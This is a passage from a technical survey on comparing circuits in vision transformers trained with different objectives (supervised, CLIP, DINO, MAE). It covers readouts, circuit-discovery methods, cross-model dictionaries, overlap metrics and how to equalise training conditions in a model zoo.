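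Sibling models, which are fine-tuned from the same parent, appear to have similar weights. Falk and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between models' weights. Among the fine-tuned models that reached at least 65% accuracy, the average distance from child to parent was 325, compared with 2,753 between parents. Children trained with SGD had moved only 3.2 from their parent, so they are nearly copies of it. The distance between parents is harder to interpret because two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order.

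Fine-tuning also makes it harder to compare objectives, because every model fine-tuned from a SimCLR model has been trained on labels and is no longer purely self-supervised.

Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, used the same plan for a larger zoo of 728 ViTs, partly because only a small fraction of Falk and colleagues' models had been released. The models are all fine-tuned from five pretrained backbones, two of them from the earlier zoo. Four backbones were pretrained with labels and one with SimCLR, so the 124 models fine-tuned from the SimCLR backbone count as only one SimCLR model in a comparison of objectives.

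The zoo's design suits its intended use. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues wanted to train networks that predict a model's accuracy from its weights, and many variations on a few backbones resemble what people upload to public repositories. They also tried to limit confounding in another zoo, where architectures vary, by deriving every model from ViT-B/16 backbones, because public checkpoints of different sizes come with different pretraining recipes.

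### Which factors these studies cover

The table at the end of this section shows how each of the six studies handled the six factors. A dash means the study kept that factor fixed, and "unrepeated" means the paper doesn't report repeating pretraining with a different seed.

None of the studies varied patch size. Only Fan and colleagues trained several objectives at several backbone sizes, and only Falk and colleagues repeated pretraining with different seeds. The training recipe usually changed along with the objective. The studies measured accuracy, compared embeddings, or analysed weights, but none traced circuits. The example of freight cars with graffiti showed that equally accurate models don't necessarily have the same circuits.

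A modest next step would be to trace circuits in Liu and colleagues' pair of models. If CLIP again had the stronger circuit for written words, the difference could not come from the training images or the patch size, which the two models share, but it could still come from the augmentations or the seed.

| Study | Objective | Data source | Patch size | Scale | Recipe | Seed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
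| Liu and colleagues | CLIP, DINO | – | – | – | same optimiser and schedule, augmentations unreported | unrepeated | accuracy, embeddings |
| Fan and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2, MAE | varied for DINOv2 only | – | 1 to 7 billion parameters | changes with objective | unrepeated | accuracy, embeddings |
| *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* | CLIP, SimCLR, supervised | COCO, YFCC and a third captioned set | no patches | – | mostly matched | unrepeated | accuracy |
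| Cui and colleagues | CLIP and four variants | two selections from YFCC | – | text encoder only | mostly matched | unrepeated | accuracy |
| Falk and colleagues | supervised, SimCLR | – | – | – | changes with objective | 6 supervised, 3 SimCLR | accuracy, weights |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues (728 models) | supervised, SimCLR | varied for supervised only | – | – | differs between backbones | unrepeated | accuracy, robustness |

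## How can circuits be compared between models with different outputs?

A circuit accounts for a particular behaviour, so researchers must choose the behaviour before looking for the circuit. They usually choose one number, called the readout, such as the model's score for "cat", and then ask which parts of the network produce it.

A supervised ViT outputs a score for every class. CLIP has no list of classes, but the similarity between an image and the caption "a photo of a cat" works much like a class score. DINO and MAE have no equivalent, because DINO's outputs don't correspond to named classes and MAE's decoder outputs pixels. To compare the circuits that recognize cats across all four models, researchers have to add a readout to at least two of them, and the choice of readout affects which circuit they find.

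### What each readout adds to the circuit

When Ding and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, they scored an image x for a concept c with a cosine similarity:

score(x, c) = cos(v(x), p(c))

Here v(x) is the image's vector and p(c) is a target vector. For CLIP, p(c) was the text encoder's vector for the concept's name. For DINOv2, it was a prototype, the average vector of reference images of the concept.

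This difference may have contributed to their finding that DINOv2 has a weaker route from simple visual features to written words. In their whole dataset, 97% of the icons don't contain the concept's written name, although the share was probably lower for the concepts they used to test reading. A prototype averaged over such icons mostly represents drawings, so a circuit that explains similarity to it needs few text features. They also tried a second target for DINOv2, the sum of the features most associated with the concept. The text route was weak with this target too, which is slight evidence against the prototype being the explanation. But the second target is somewhat circular, because it consists of the same kind of features that the circuit is supposed to reveal.

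Linear probes can give all four models the same kind of readout, a class score, if researchers train them on the same labelled images with the same settings. But a probe learns to use any feature that predicts the label, even if the backbone's own objective didn't reward it. MAE's circuit may therefore show how to extract labels from the model more than what the model normally does. MAE's probe also tends to be less accurate, and its accuracy changes with the depth of the decoder used to train MAE.

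The native loss is the readout closest to what each model learned to do. But a circuit for rebuilding missing pixels and one for matching captions would differ even if the two backbones were identical, so this readout can't isolate the objective's effect on the backbone.

| Readout | Available for | What it builds into the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Native class score | supervised, CLIP | the list of labels, or the wording of the caption |
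| Identical linear probe | all four | anything that predicts the labels in the probe's training images |
| Class-mean prototype | all four | the typical image of the class, including its usual background |
| Native loss | all four, if the zoo keeps the training-only parts | a different task for each objective |

The linear probe seems the best main readout for a zoo, with the prototype as a check. The supervised and CLIP models should get a probe too, even though they have their own scores, because comparing their probe circuits with their native circuits would show how much the probe changes the result. Subtracting the average score over all classes, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does, also helps, because the circuit may otherwise include parts that raise every score equally.

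### Three ways to find a circuit

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits among the connections between attention heads and MLPs. Its method, Vi-CD, needs pairs of images, such as a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph after software has replaced the zebra with plausible background.

Vi-CD runs the network on both images and saves the output of every head and MLP. It then goes through the connections one at a time, replacing each connection's value with the corresponding value from the zebra-free image, a technique called activation patching. If the class score hardly changes, it removes the connection permanently. To keep the search manageable, Vi-CD treats all the heads in a layer as having one shared input. This leaves about 2,000 connections in ViT-Base, compared with about 11,600 if every head had its own input.

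In a supervised ViT-Base, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had nearly perfect accuracy on their class. Circuits found with EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

Vi-CD's edited images keep the original background, so a connection that carries only background information looks unnecessary. Chen and colleagues found that a supervised ViT relied on bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. Vi-CD would probably miss this, because the feeder stays in the image when the hummingbird is edited out. Vi-CD therefore can't show whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than DINO does. It is also unclear which readout the Vi-CD paper's CLIP circuits explain, because the method section describes similarity to text vectors but a figure caption describes a linear probe.

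The other two methods look for circuits among features, since a single head or MLP can do several unrelated things. The residual replacement study trains an SAE on the residual stream at each layer. It then estimates how much a feature u affects the readout m through a feature d in the next layer:

importance(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

The first two factors are gradients, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. This kind of estimate is called attribution. Starting at the last layer, the method selects the features that matter most for the readout, then the features in the previous layer that matter most for those, and so on back to the first layer. It averages each feature over all patches, which keeps the circuit small but discards where in the image the feature was active.

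Gradients in ViTs are noisy, and correcting for the noise changed how the models compared. With the correction, circuits preserved 94.1% of the readout in the supervised ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. Without it, the figures were 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%. The gap between the supervised ViT and CLIP was therefore 11.8 points with the correction and 22.0 without it. Some of the measured difference between two training objectives may therefore come from the method used to find the circuits.

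The third method uses CLTs, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison of CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT. A CLT reproduces each MLP's output from a few active features in that layer and all earlier ones:

zₗ = φ(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

In these equations, xₗ is the input of the MLP in layer l, Eₗ is a learned encoder matrix, and φ is a function that sets most values to zero. The vector zₗ holds the feature activations, each D is a learned decoder matrix from one layer to another, and ŷₗ is the reconstructed output. Training minimises the squared error ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖², summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using too many features.

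Chen and colleagues use these matrices to calculate the weight of the connection from feature s to a later feature t. They add up the vectors that s writes to the layers in between and take the dot product of that sum with t's encoder vector. This weight is the same for every image. For a single image, they use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes some layers of a network better than others. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on two CLIP models. In the model with 32-pixel patches, the CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9. A circuit might therefore look sparser in the middle layers because the CLT misses more there.

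Models also differ in how well a dictionary fits them. Ding and colleagues trained single-layer transcoders with nearly the same settings on CLIP and DINOv2, and these explained 92.2% of the variance in CLIP and 98.0% in DINOv2. Matching dictionaries on reconstruction error may be fairer than matching them on size. But a larger dictionary can split one feature into several, which makes circuits look bigger, so a zoo's makers should report results for both.

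It isn't clear whether CLTs or SAEs give better circuits. Chen and colleagues report that CLT circuits beat SAE circuits by 24.4% on faithfulness in CLIP. In the residual replacement study, though, the gradient correction alone improved SAE circuits in CLIP by 30 points. A zoo could use one feature method throughout and run Vi-CD on a few models, because Vi-CD, unlike a CLT, tests attention heads directly.

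### Measuring how much a circuit explains

Faithfulness measures how much of the readout survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(G) is the readout of the whole network, m(C) is the readout with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the readout with everything ablated. If the cat score is 12 in the whole network, 10 with only the circuit intact and 2 with everything ablated, the faithfulness is (10 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.8. Subtracting m(∅) makes an empty circuit score zero.

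Faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate activations. Chen and colleagues replace them with their mean, the residual replacement study uses the median, and Vi-CD uses values from the edited image. Żukowska and colleagues report the circuit's classification accuracy instead of faithfulness. A faithfulness of 0.8 in one paper and 0.9 in another is therefore weak evidence of which model has the more compact circuit.

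Every circuit needs to be tested on its own, because features with high attribution don't necessarily work without the rest of the model. When Ding and colleagues kept only their CLIP circuits, the readout was about as low as with a random set of features of the same size. They then restored the most active features outside the circuit. Restoring 3% of them recovered about half of the readout, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. With the same additions, the readout from random circuits stayed very low, so the original circuits did contain something necessary.

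### Giving features the same number in different models

If head 3 in layer 5 of a CLIP model responds to fur, there is no reason to expect head 3 in layer 5 of a DINO model to do the same. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 7, along with their weights, would not change the network's behaviour. The same is true of neurons in an MLP. Training starts from random weights, so the order of heads and neurons is arbitrary, as is the order of features in separately trained SAEs.

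Researchers can compare circuits directly within one model because the numbering is fixed. Żukowska and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity of the circuits' connections. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis was more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis than to the one for revolvers. They couldn't have used this measure to compare a corgi circuit in CLIP with one in DINO.

A joint dictionary solves the numbering problem by learning one list of features for two or more models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In a crosscoder, a common version for two models, both models process the same input, and the dictionary averages their encoded activations and keeps only the largest values. Each decoder then tries to reconstruct its own model's activations from those features. For example, feature 812 may correspond to different directions in CLIP and DINO, but the number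 812 refers to the same feature in both models. A universal SAE extends this approach to several vision models. All these methods require matching the models' tokens, which is harder when their patch grids differ.

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, ICML 2026) presented Universal Circuits, which extend CLTs across models as well as layers. They trained these on pairs of large vision models, found a pruned circuit for each class in each model, and kept the features that appeared in both circuits. A few hundred shared features per pair recovered 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. They interpret this to mean that the two models weight the same concepts differently.

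They also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the second model, which suggests that the shared features are more than a statistical match. But retaining 89% to 98% of the accuracy doesn't show that the models share that much of their computation, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. The remaining features could matter a lot for unusual images, such as a cat without fur.

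### What a joint dictionary could miss or invent

A joint dictionary has limited space, and a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps only one model. This favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, studied the problem in language models. They measured how exclusive each feature was by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

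exclusivity to model A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value of 1 means a feature exists only in model A, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama averaged only 0.89.

Their alternative reserves part of the dictionary for each model. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. It found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard version, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it wrongly assigned to one model.

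A standard joint dictionary could miss a feature that only CLIP has, such as one for written words, and make the zoo's training objectives look more similar than they are. Reserving a section of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model could exaggerate the differences. The number of exclusive features also depends partly on the size of that section, which the researcher chooses (5% of the features in one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments).

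A joint dictionary might also merge features that represent different things. If most freight cars in the images have graffiti, one model's graffiti feature and another's freight-car feature would be active on many of the same images, and the dictionary could treat them as one. Testing the merged feature on clean freight cars and on graffitied walls would help detect this. It would also be useful to train a joint dictionary on two CLIP models that differ only in seed, because any exclusive features it finds can't be due to the objective.

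### Three measurements for every model

A zoo's makers could record three properties of each circuit. One is its size at a fixed faithfulness, meaning the smallest number of features that reaches a faithfulness of, for example, 0.8. Circuit sizes can be compared without matching features across models, but they can be sensitive to the threshold. In Ding and colleagues' recovery test, a small increase in the number of features raised the readout from half to nearly all of its original value. Recording faithfulness at many circuit sizes would show whether the ranking of objectives depends on the threshold.

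Circuits can also be compared by how their features are distributed over relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. The simplest version counts the features at each depth, but weighted versions can give quite different results. Ding and colleagues pass credit backwards from the readout and count it again at each layer it goes through. If every layer in a 12-layer model drew equally on the input and all earlier layers, the first layer would receive half of the credit and the last layer only 1/13, because credit can reach early layers by more routes. This may partly explain why Ding and colleagues' results for CLIP pointed to earlier layers than Chen and colleagues' did.

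The third measurement is feature overlap with another model's circuit, corrected for chance. Imagine that a joint dictionary has 1,000 features that are active on photos of cats. CLIP's cat circuit has 200 of them, DINO's has 300, and 100 features are in both. The Dice score, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total size of the two circuits, is

2 × 100 / (200 + 300) = 0.40

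If the circuits were random, each of CLIP's 200 features would have a 300 in 1,000 chance of also being in DINO's circuit, so the expected overlap would be 60 features and the expected Dice score would be 0.24. The residual replacement study subtracts this expected score from the observed one, which gives 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. The highest possible Dice score is 0.80, because the circuits can share at most CLIP's 200 features. The observed score is therefore 0.16 / (0.80 − 0.24), or 29%, of the way from chance to the maximum.

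The correction depends on which features the random sets are drawn from. If researchers drew them from a whole dictionary of 10,000 features, most of which never respond to cats, they would expect only 6 shared features. The corrected score would then rise from 0.16 to about 0.38, making the circuits look much more alike even though the models had not changed. Random sets should therefore come from features that are active on the same images, with the same number from each layer as in the real circuits.

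Even a perfect correction for chance doesn't establish how much overlap to expect between equivalent circuits. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class in the same model from different samples of images, the Jaccard similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two random circuits with 200 out of 2,000 connections would have an expected similarity of about 0.05, so the agreement was far above chance but well short of 1. Circuits from two models with different objectives could therefore have a similarity of 0.7 and differ no more than circuits extracted from one model with different images.

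### Circuits can differ and still do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading structural differences between circuits can be in language models. The researchers gave five Pythia models a simple copying task, in which the model has to predict D when A B C appears again after a sequence such as A B C D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each condition in each model, 75 in total.

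Circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. When the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands, the connections specific to one band also helped on the others. In all models except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the extraction method picks one of many subgraphs that work equally well.

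The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit instead of only the selected connections. In this study, doing so raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

These results come from comparisons within single language models, and those comparisons didn't test whether individual features specialise. A feature circuit in a ViT might be a better guide to the mechanism than a set of connections. Even so, a larger circuit or a low overlap shouldn't count as strong evidence that two objectives produce different mechanisms.

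A transfer test would provide better evidence. In the overlap example, researchers could take the 200 joint features in CLIP's cat circuit, keep only those features in DINO, and measure faithfulness. If DINO's own circuit reaches 0.80 and CLIP's reaches 0.78 in DINO, the difference between the two sets of features hardly matters for this readout. If CLIP's reaches only 0.30, DINO probably relies on features outside CLIP's circuit. Repeating the test on sketches or on cats without fur would show whether circuits that agree on ordinary photos also agree on those images.

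The test must also be able to detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. Direct ablations showed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the circuit methods detected the difference. A zoo could include a similar pair of ViTs, one trained on images where only shape identifies the class and the other on images where only texture does. If the circuit measurements showed no difference between these two models, finding none between CLIP and DINO would be very weak evidence that their circuits are similar.

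## What must stay equal when only the objective changes?

Replacing CLIP with DINO in a training script changes the loss and usually also the augmentations, the batch size and the number of patches the backbone processes per image. The new loss doesn't work without some of these changes. Others are just carried over from the original papers, and a zoo's makers can remove them.

### The parts of each objective

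Supervised classification uses cross-entropy. The output layer gives every class c a score s(c), and the loss for an image with label y is

L = −log p(y), with p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ_c exp(s(c))

CLIP's loss has the same form, but the captions in the batch take the place of the classes. For N pairs with image vectors aᵢ and caption vectors bᵢ, all scaled to length 1, half of the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(aᵢ · bᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ · bⱼ / τ) ]

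The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The other half of the loss matches captions to images in the same way, and CLIP averages the two halves. Because the wrong answers come from the batch, a larger batch makes the task harder. A random guess has a 1 in 4,096 chance of picking the right caption from a batch of 4,096, and a 1 in 32,768 chance with the original CLIP's batch of 32,768.

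In DINO, the teacher and the student each turn a crop into probabilities over a long list of outputs, which have no fixed meaning. For a teacher crop u and a student crop v, the loss is

L(u, v) = −Σ_k P_teacher(k | u) × log P_student(k | v)

The usual recipe takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image. Since the teacher receives only the large ones, the loss covers 18 pairs of different crops. The moving average that sets the teacher's weights is

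θ_teacher ← λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_student, with λ just below 1

Both networks could get a low loss by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. DINO prevents this partly by centring, which uses the mean of the teacher's outputs in the batch (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, 2023). The loss for one image therefore depends slightly on the other images in the batch.

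For MAE, with M as the set of masked patches, xᵢ as a real patch and x̂ᵢ as its reconstruction, the loss is

L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The patch counts in this table assume images of 224×224 pixels, patches of 16×16 and small crops of 96×96.

| | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | a label | the matching caption | the teacher's output for another crop | the missing pixels |
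| Networks used only in training | output layer | text encoder | teacher, output heads | decoder |
| Patches processed per image | 196 | 196 | 680 by the student, 392 by the teacher | 49 |
| Usual augmentations | often strong | light cropping | ten crops with colour changes | light cropping |
| Loss depends on the rest of the batch | no | strongly | slightly | no |

DINO's student processes about 14 times as many patches per image as MAE's backbone. MAE's backbone also never receives a complete image during training, although researchers would normally use complete images to trace its circuits. When He and colleagues put placeholders for the missing patches into the backbone during training, linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to a similar mismatch, since the placeholders are absent in real use. Leaving out the placeholders avoids this mismatch, but the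 backbone still processes more patches after training than during it. Tracing some MAE circuits on a random quarter of the patches would show whether this change affects the circuits.

### Which parts define the objective

One way to decide whether a part of the training setup belongs to the objective is to check whether the task becomes trivial or stops working without it. Without masking, for example, MAE would only have to copy its input pixels.

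DINO is harder to separate into parts. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (*Two Global Crops Suffice*, 2026) retrained it many times on ImageNet with a large ViT, changing the crops or the loss. They also tested DINOv2's additional loss, masked prediction, which trains the student to match the teacher's features for patches hidden from the student.

The two measures were nearest-neighbour accuracy and part matching. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of images that get the right label from the ten most similar training images. Part matching tests whether the model can find the same point on two objects of the same kind, such as the left ear on two different cats.

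| Loss | Crops | Nearest-neighbour accuracy (%) | Part matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO + masked prediction | 2 large, 8 small | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| DINO | 2 large, 8 small | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| DINO | 4 large | 74.6 | 32.9 |
| DINO | 2 large | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| DINO | 1 large, 8 small | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| DINO | 1 large, with four different colour changes | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| DINO | 4 large, from two images of the same class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
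| Masked prediction only | 2 large | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The essential part seems to be matching two large crops from different places in the same image. The small crops are optional, but they add 6.7 points to nearest-neighbour accuracy and less than one point to part matching. Some of that gain could come from extra computation, since the student processes 680 patches per image with the small crops and 392 without them. Extra computation probably doesn't explain all of it, because a model trained with four large crops processed 784 patches per image and recovered only a third of the difference. That model used half the learning rate, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

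Every objective in the zoo should also draw its large crops from the same range of sizes, because a difference in cropping could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between objectives. With two large crops of a fixed size, nearest-neighbour accuracy was highest when each crop covered 40% of the image, and part matching was highest when each covered 60%.

MAE changes both the input and the objective, since its backbone sees only a quarter of each image and has to support the reconstruction of the rest. A zoo could help separate these changes by including a few supervised models trained on a random quarter of the patches. If their circuits resembled MAE's more than those of ordinary supervised models did, the missing patches would be a likely cause of the resemblance.

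### What can be made equal

Colour changes accompany DINO but don't define it, so the zoo's makers could remove them from DINO or add them to every other objective, which seems better. Earlier work that He and colleagues cite found that using only crops reduced accuracy by 28% for SimCLR and 13% for BYOL, two other methods that match views. MAE is much less sensitive. Its linear probe accuracy was 65.7% without augmentation, 73.5% with random crops, and 71.9% with crops and colour changes, so sharing the colour changes would lower its accuracy by 1.6 points. Sunagad and colleagues cite evidence that the need for augmentation decreases as datasets grow, so removing colour changes might hurt DINO less in a zoo with a lot of data.

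CLIP can also train with strong augmentations. Cui and colleagues list those used by several CLIP variants: crops covering 20% to 100% of the image, colour changes, blur, horizontal flips, and conversion to greyscale for a fifth of the images. Greyscale and flips could distort circuits, because a caption may still mention a red car after the car has turned grey, and a flip mirrors written words. I would be wary of both in a zoo meant to study how models read, and a simple fix is to leave them out for every objective.

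A few extra models trained with each objective's usual augmentations would show how much this equalising changes the circuits.

Batch size can also be equal, so that models that have seen the same number of images have also had the same number of weight updates. Cui and colleagues trained their CLIP models with batches of 4,096, and Fan and colleagues used the same size for MAE, so 4,096 is a reasonable choice for the whole zoo. This puts CLIP at some disadvantage, because it does worse with small batches, according to *SuperCLIP* (2025), which reduces the problem by adding a second loss that doesn't depend on the batch.

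The extra networks that some objectives require, such as CLIP's text encoder, have no counterpart in the other objectives, so the best option is to keep each one fixed throughout the zoo. Their size matters. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was 29.9% with a one-layer text encoder, 34.3% with six layers and 32.8% with twelve.

DINO also produces two trained backbones, the student and the teacher. The teacher's weights are an average over many updates, which could make its features less noisy than those of a network without averaging. A zoo should either keep the student or save a moving average of the weights for every objective.

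### When should training stop?

There are at least four reasonable rules for deciding when models have had equal training:

- Every model sees the same number of images.
- Every model uses the same amount of compute.
- Every model trains until a linear probe reaches the same accuracy.
- Every model trains until it stops improving.

The choice can change which objective looks best. The table below gives invented part-matching scores, with the number of images seen in brackets. In this example, each image takes 1 unit of compute for the supervised model, 2 for CLIP, 4 for DINO and 0.5 for MAE.

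| Stopping rule | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | MAE | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal images | 30 (400M) | 28 (400M) | 35 (400M) | 20 (400M) | DINO |
| Equal compute | 30 (400M) | 22 (200M) | 24 (100M) | 25 (800M) | Supervised |
| Probe accuracy of 60% | 20 (100M) | 22 (200M) | 29 (200M) | 33 (1,600M) | MAE |
| Own convergence | 30 (400M) | 42 (1,600M) | 37 (800M) | 33 (1,600M) | CLIP |

Each model's learning curve is the same in every row, and only the stopping point changes. DINO benefits from matching the number of images because it processes many patches from each one. MAE benefits from matching probe accuracy because it learns to separate the classes slowly and so trains the longest.

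He et al. compared MAE with MoCo v3, which learns to match different views of the same image. The large MoCo v3 model stopped improving after 300 passes through ImageNet, while MAE was still improving after 1,600. On the same hardware, MAE's 1,600 passes took 31 hours and MoCo v3's 300 took 36. Stopping both at 300 passes would leave MAE undertrained, and giving both the same time would train MAE on more than five times as many images.

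Equal probe accuracy doesn't guarantee equally good features. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained one type of ViT with several objectives, using equal compute and images from the same source. On ImageNet, a linear probe scored 73.0% with their CLIP-style model and 61.5% with their DINOv2-style model. But after further training with a language model, the DINOv2-style model scored higher on questions about images, 49.3% to 47.5%. The probe averaged the patch tokens, which may have put the DINOv2-style model at a disadvantage, since part of its loss acts on the CLS token. Getting it to 73.0% on this probe could have taken far more training than the CLIP-style model received.

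Whether a model has converged, meaning that more training no longer improves it, also depends on the measurement. When Brown and colleagues trained the CLIP-style model for more than six times as long, its accuracy on a fuller ImageNet probe rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but its score on questions about images, measured after the same training with a language model, fell from 43.2% to 41.6%.

Some studies fix the number of updates instead. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) trains each method for 80,000 updates. Equal updates mean equal numbers of images only if the batch sizes match.

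Training every model on the same number of images is probably the best main rule for a zoo, because it equalizes exposure to the data and doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark. But the makers should save checkpoints throughout training so that they can later compare models by other rules, such as equal compute. If CLIP and DINO have different cat circuits at equal images but not at equal compute, the difference may reflect the amount of training more than the objective.

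Most recipes gradually lower the learning rate to near zero, so a checkpoint saved halfway through a run, when the rate is still high, isn't equivalent to a model whose training finished there. To avoid this, Brown and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up for their main models. They could then finish training a model from any checkpoint by lowering the rate over the last 10% of that model's total training.

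Suppose a zoo needs finished models at 100, 200, 400 and 800 million images. Four separate runs would process 1,500 million images. With this method, the main run processes 800 million. The three shorter models branch off from it at 90, 180 and 360 million and train on another 10, 20 and 40 million, which brings the total to 870 million. The four models share most of their training, so they can't count as separate seeds.

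### Smaller steps between objectives

Supervised classification and CLIP differ both in the supervision (labels or captions) and in how the loss uses it. Intermediate objectives can separate these two changes.

The smallest change in objective is from CLIP to SigLIP, which replaces the softmax over the whole batch with a sigmoid that classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not. The false pairs still come from the batch, so batch size may still matter. When Liu and colleagues made this change and connected each backbone to a language model, the average score on questions about images went from 41.4 to 40.8, but with only one model for each loss, this is not clear evidence of a difference.

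A larger step is to replace matching with captioning. A decoder reads the backbone's patch tokens and predicts the caption y one token at a time:

L = −(1/|y|) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | image, earlier tokens)

This loss doesn't need other images, and unlike CLIP it gives the patch tokens a direct role. The decoder can sometimes predict the next word from the previous ones without using the image. A variant called CapPa limits this reliance on text by giving 75% of the weight to a second loss, in which the decoder predicts all the tokens at once without receiving any of them as input.

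In Brown and colleagues' comparison, the linear probe scored 73.0% for the CLIP-style model, 72.0% for ordinary captioning and 69.6% for CapPa. The 1.0-point gap between the CLIP-style model and ordinary captioning is hard to interpret, because the captioning models had smaller batches and much lower weight decay. The two captioning models had the same listed settings, so the change in the loss is a more likely cause of the 2.4-point gap between them.

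The next step removes word order. In SuperClass, which Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, introduced, the tokens of the caption become the image's labels. There is no text encoder or decoder, just an output layer with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is a cross-entropy with several correct answers:

L = −Σ_c q(c) × log p(c), with q(c) = w(c) / (sum of w over the caption's tokens)

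The target q(c) is zero for tokens that aren't in the caption. The weight w(c) is ln(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of captions and n is the number that contain token c, so rare tokens count for more. If "a" appears in 500,000 of a million captions and "fox" in 1,000, their weights are about 0.7 and 6.9.

Huang and colleagues found that SuperClass does about as well as CLIP when both are used to train a large ViT on the same web data. After they fitted a text encoder to the finished SuperClass backbone, the model reached 79.7% on ImageNet without training on its labels, compared with 79.0% for CLIP. Their main reservation is that SuperClass ignores word order and the relations between objects, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" give identical targets.

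SuperClass is useful for a zoo because it trains on captions, as CLIP does, but uses a classification loss, as the supervised model does. If its circuits resembled CLIP's, the captions would probably explain why CLIP differs from the supervised model. If they resembled the supervised model's, the contrastive loss would be the likely explanation. SuperClass normally averages the patch tokens, so it would have to be changed to use the CLS token if the other models did.

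Adding masked prediction to DINO is another small change in the objective. In Sunagad and colleagues' experiments, it raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 1.3 points and part matching by 10.5 points, so it might change circuits for object parts more than circuits for whole categories. Masked prediction collapsed when used without DINO's other loss, which shows that it differs from MAE. MAE's targets are real pixels, so a network can't reduce the loss much by giving the same answer for every image. Here the targets are the teacher's features, which change during training and can become uninformative along with the student's.

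### A minimal set of four

The four training objectives should be supervised classification, CLIP with its softmax loss, DINO without masked prediction, and MAE. Each uses a different kind of target, and leaving masked prediction out of DINO keeps it distinct from MAE.

Leaving out SigLIP probably loses the least. Without SuperClass, researchers using the zoo can't tell whether a difference between CLIP and the supervised model comes from the captions or the contrastive loss. Without captioning, they can't test whether predicting words in order produces circuits for relations between objects. Leaving out masked prediction is a practical problem, because many researchers use DINOv2 and couldn't assume that results for DINO apply to it. The set also excludes hybrids such as *Sapiens2* (2026), which combines MAE's reconstruction loss with a student and teacher that match views.

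The additional objectives don't have to be crossed with every other factor. In the 64-combination design, each would add 16 combinations, so all three would take at least 48 models. Training SuperClass, captioning and DINO with masked prediction on one combination of data, patch size, scale and recipe, with three seeds each, would take nine. Those nine models would show which part of the change from one main objective to another matters most in that setting, but not whether the effects of the additional objectives depend on the other factors. If the budget covers only one additional objective, SuperClass is probably the best choice for studying the effect of language, and DINO with masked prediction for explaining models people already use.

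## Which training data can all objectives share?

A zoo with all four objectives needs images with both labels for supervised classification and captions for CLIP. DINO and MAE can train on the same images without the text. Other researchers also need access to the images so they can add a seed or an objective later.

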